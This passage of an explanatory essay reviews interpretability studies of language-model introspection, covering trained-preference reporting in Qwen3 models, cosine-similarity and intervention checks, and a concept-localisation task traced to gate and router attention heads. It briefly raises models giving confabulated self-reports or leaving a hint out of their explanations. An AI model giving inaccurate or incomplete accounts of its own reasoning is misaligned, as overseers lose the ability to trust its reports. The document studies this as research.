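They repeated the experiment in which models learn random preferences on behalf of characters, using open Qwen3 models whose internals they could examine. After 1,000 training steps, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Accurate reports appeared well after accurate choices, without any training on reports.

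They removed the trained adjustments from the network a few layers at a time to see what had changed. The later version depended on adjustments five or six layers earlier than the first version did. They suggest that a preference has to be available early enough for the network's existing mechanisms to put it into words. An experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model supports this. When they trained all 40 layers, the model learned to choose well but couldn't report its preferences accurately. Its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

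They then tested whether choices and reports use the same parts of the network. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small set of extra weights on top of the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model and another on top of the late version, to learn that character's preferences. Both models in every pair chose well, but only one reported the preferences accurately.

For each model, they estimated how much every component of the extra weights contributed to choices, giving a list of scores *a*, and to reports, giving a list *b*. They compared the two with the cosine similarity:

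similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The similarity score is 1 if the two lists have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. The average score was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the others, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

These scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them with an intervention. They ranked the extra weights by their importance for one task, switched on only the most important, and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the *other* task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer groups of weights to recover a given share of that behaviour.

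This is good evidence that, in this setting, accurate reports and choices share a source. The source could be a stored fact about the character, such as Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings. But the model gave each report in a separate context where it had made no choice, so it had no particular decision to look back on. The result therefore concerns access to a stored preference and doesn't show that a model can consult the state behind one loan decision.

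The comparison also has a weakness, because all the accurate reporters used the later version of the model as their base and all the inaccurate ones used the earlier version. The extra training might have increased the overlap for reasons unrelated to accurate reporting, although the experiments with layers make this less likely.

The two groups' similarity scores also overlap, so the scores can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model that reports accurately but has a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports through a separate mechanism. They also caution that their method covers only simple preferences over five attributes, learned through small sets of added weights.

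### Criteria for introspective reports

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, use four criteria from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. They separate several things that people might mean when they say that a model "knows" why it answered:

- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** the report depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
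- **Internality:** this dependence runs through the network's internal states. A model that works out its preferences by reading its own earlier answers fails this criterion.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the network represents something about its own state and reports that. If an activation for "bread" merely makes the model write "bread", the activation has turned directly into words.

The last criterion, grounding, is the hardest to test. Atkinson and colleagues measure accuracy and provide evidence of grounding, but the model could be turning a stored preference fairly directly into a reported number. Eftekharizadeh's controls test grounding by checking whether the explanation depends on which option the cue named.

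Zou and colleagues designed a task to make such alternatives less likely. They gave a model a prompt with ten labelled words and either added a concept to the activations at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The prompt's text was the same in both cases, and only the first word of the answer counted, so the model couldn't get clues from anything it had already written. It couldn't succeed by naming the concept, since the right answer was a position.

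The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Located the added concept | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 | 87.8 |

Zou and colleagues chose the concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials, so these figures come from favourable cases. When the researchers added random directions of the same size, accuracy fell below chance, so the models weren't responding only to the size of the disturbance.

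The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information between words. "Gate heads" influence whether the model reports a change, and "router heads" help select the position. When they made the router heads attend to a different word, the models most often named that word, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

They could also suppress reports of a change by resetting the gate heads to their normal values, even when the router heads still carried information about its position. A network can therefore output "none" even when it contains information that could guide a report. Something similar might happen when a model leaves a hint out of its explanation, but the experiment didn't test this.

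Critics cited by Zou and colleagues argue that results like these could come from a general ability to detect anomalies. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly can count as introspection if the report is grounded and internal, and doesn't simply turn the change into an answer. That seems reasonable for a report that something unusual has happened, but such a report doesn't describe a procedure, a decisive input or a step of reasoning, so it doesn't directly test any of the three kinds of self-explanation. For example, a model that can locate a concept planted in its activations may still be unable to tell an applicant whether her postcode affected its decision.
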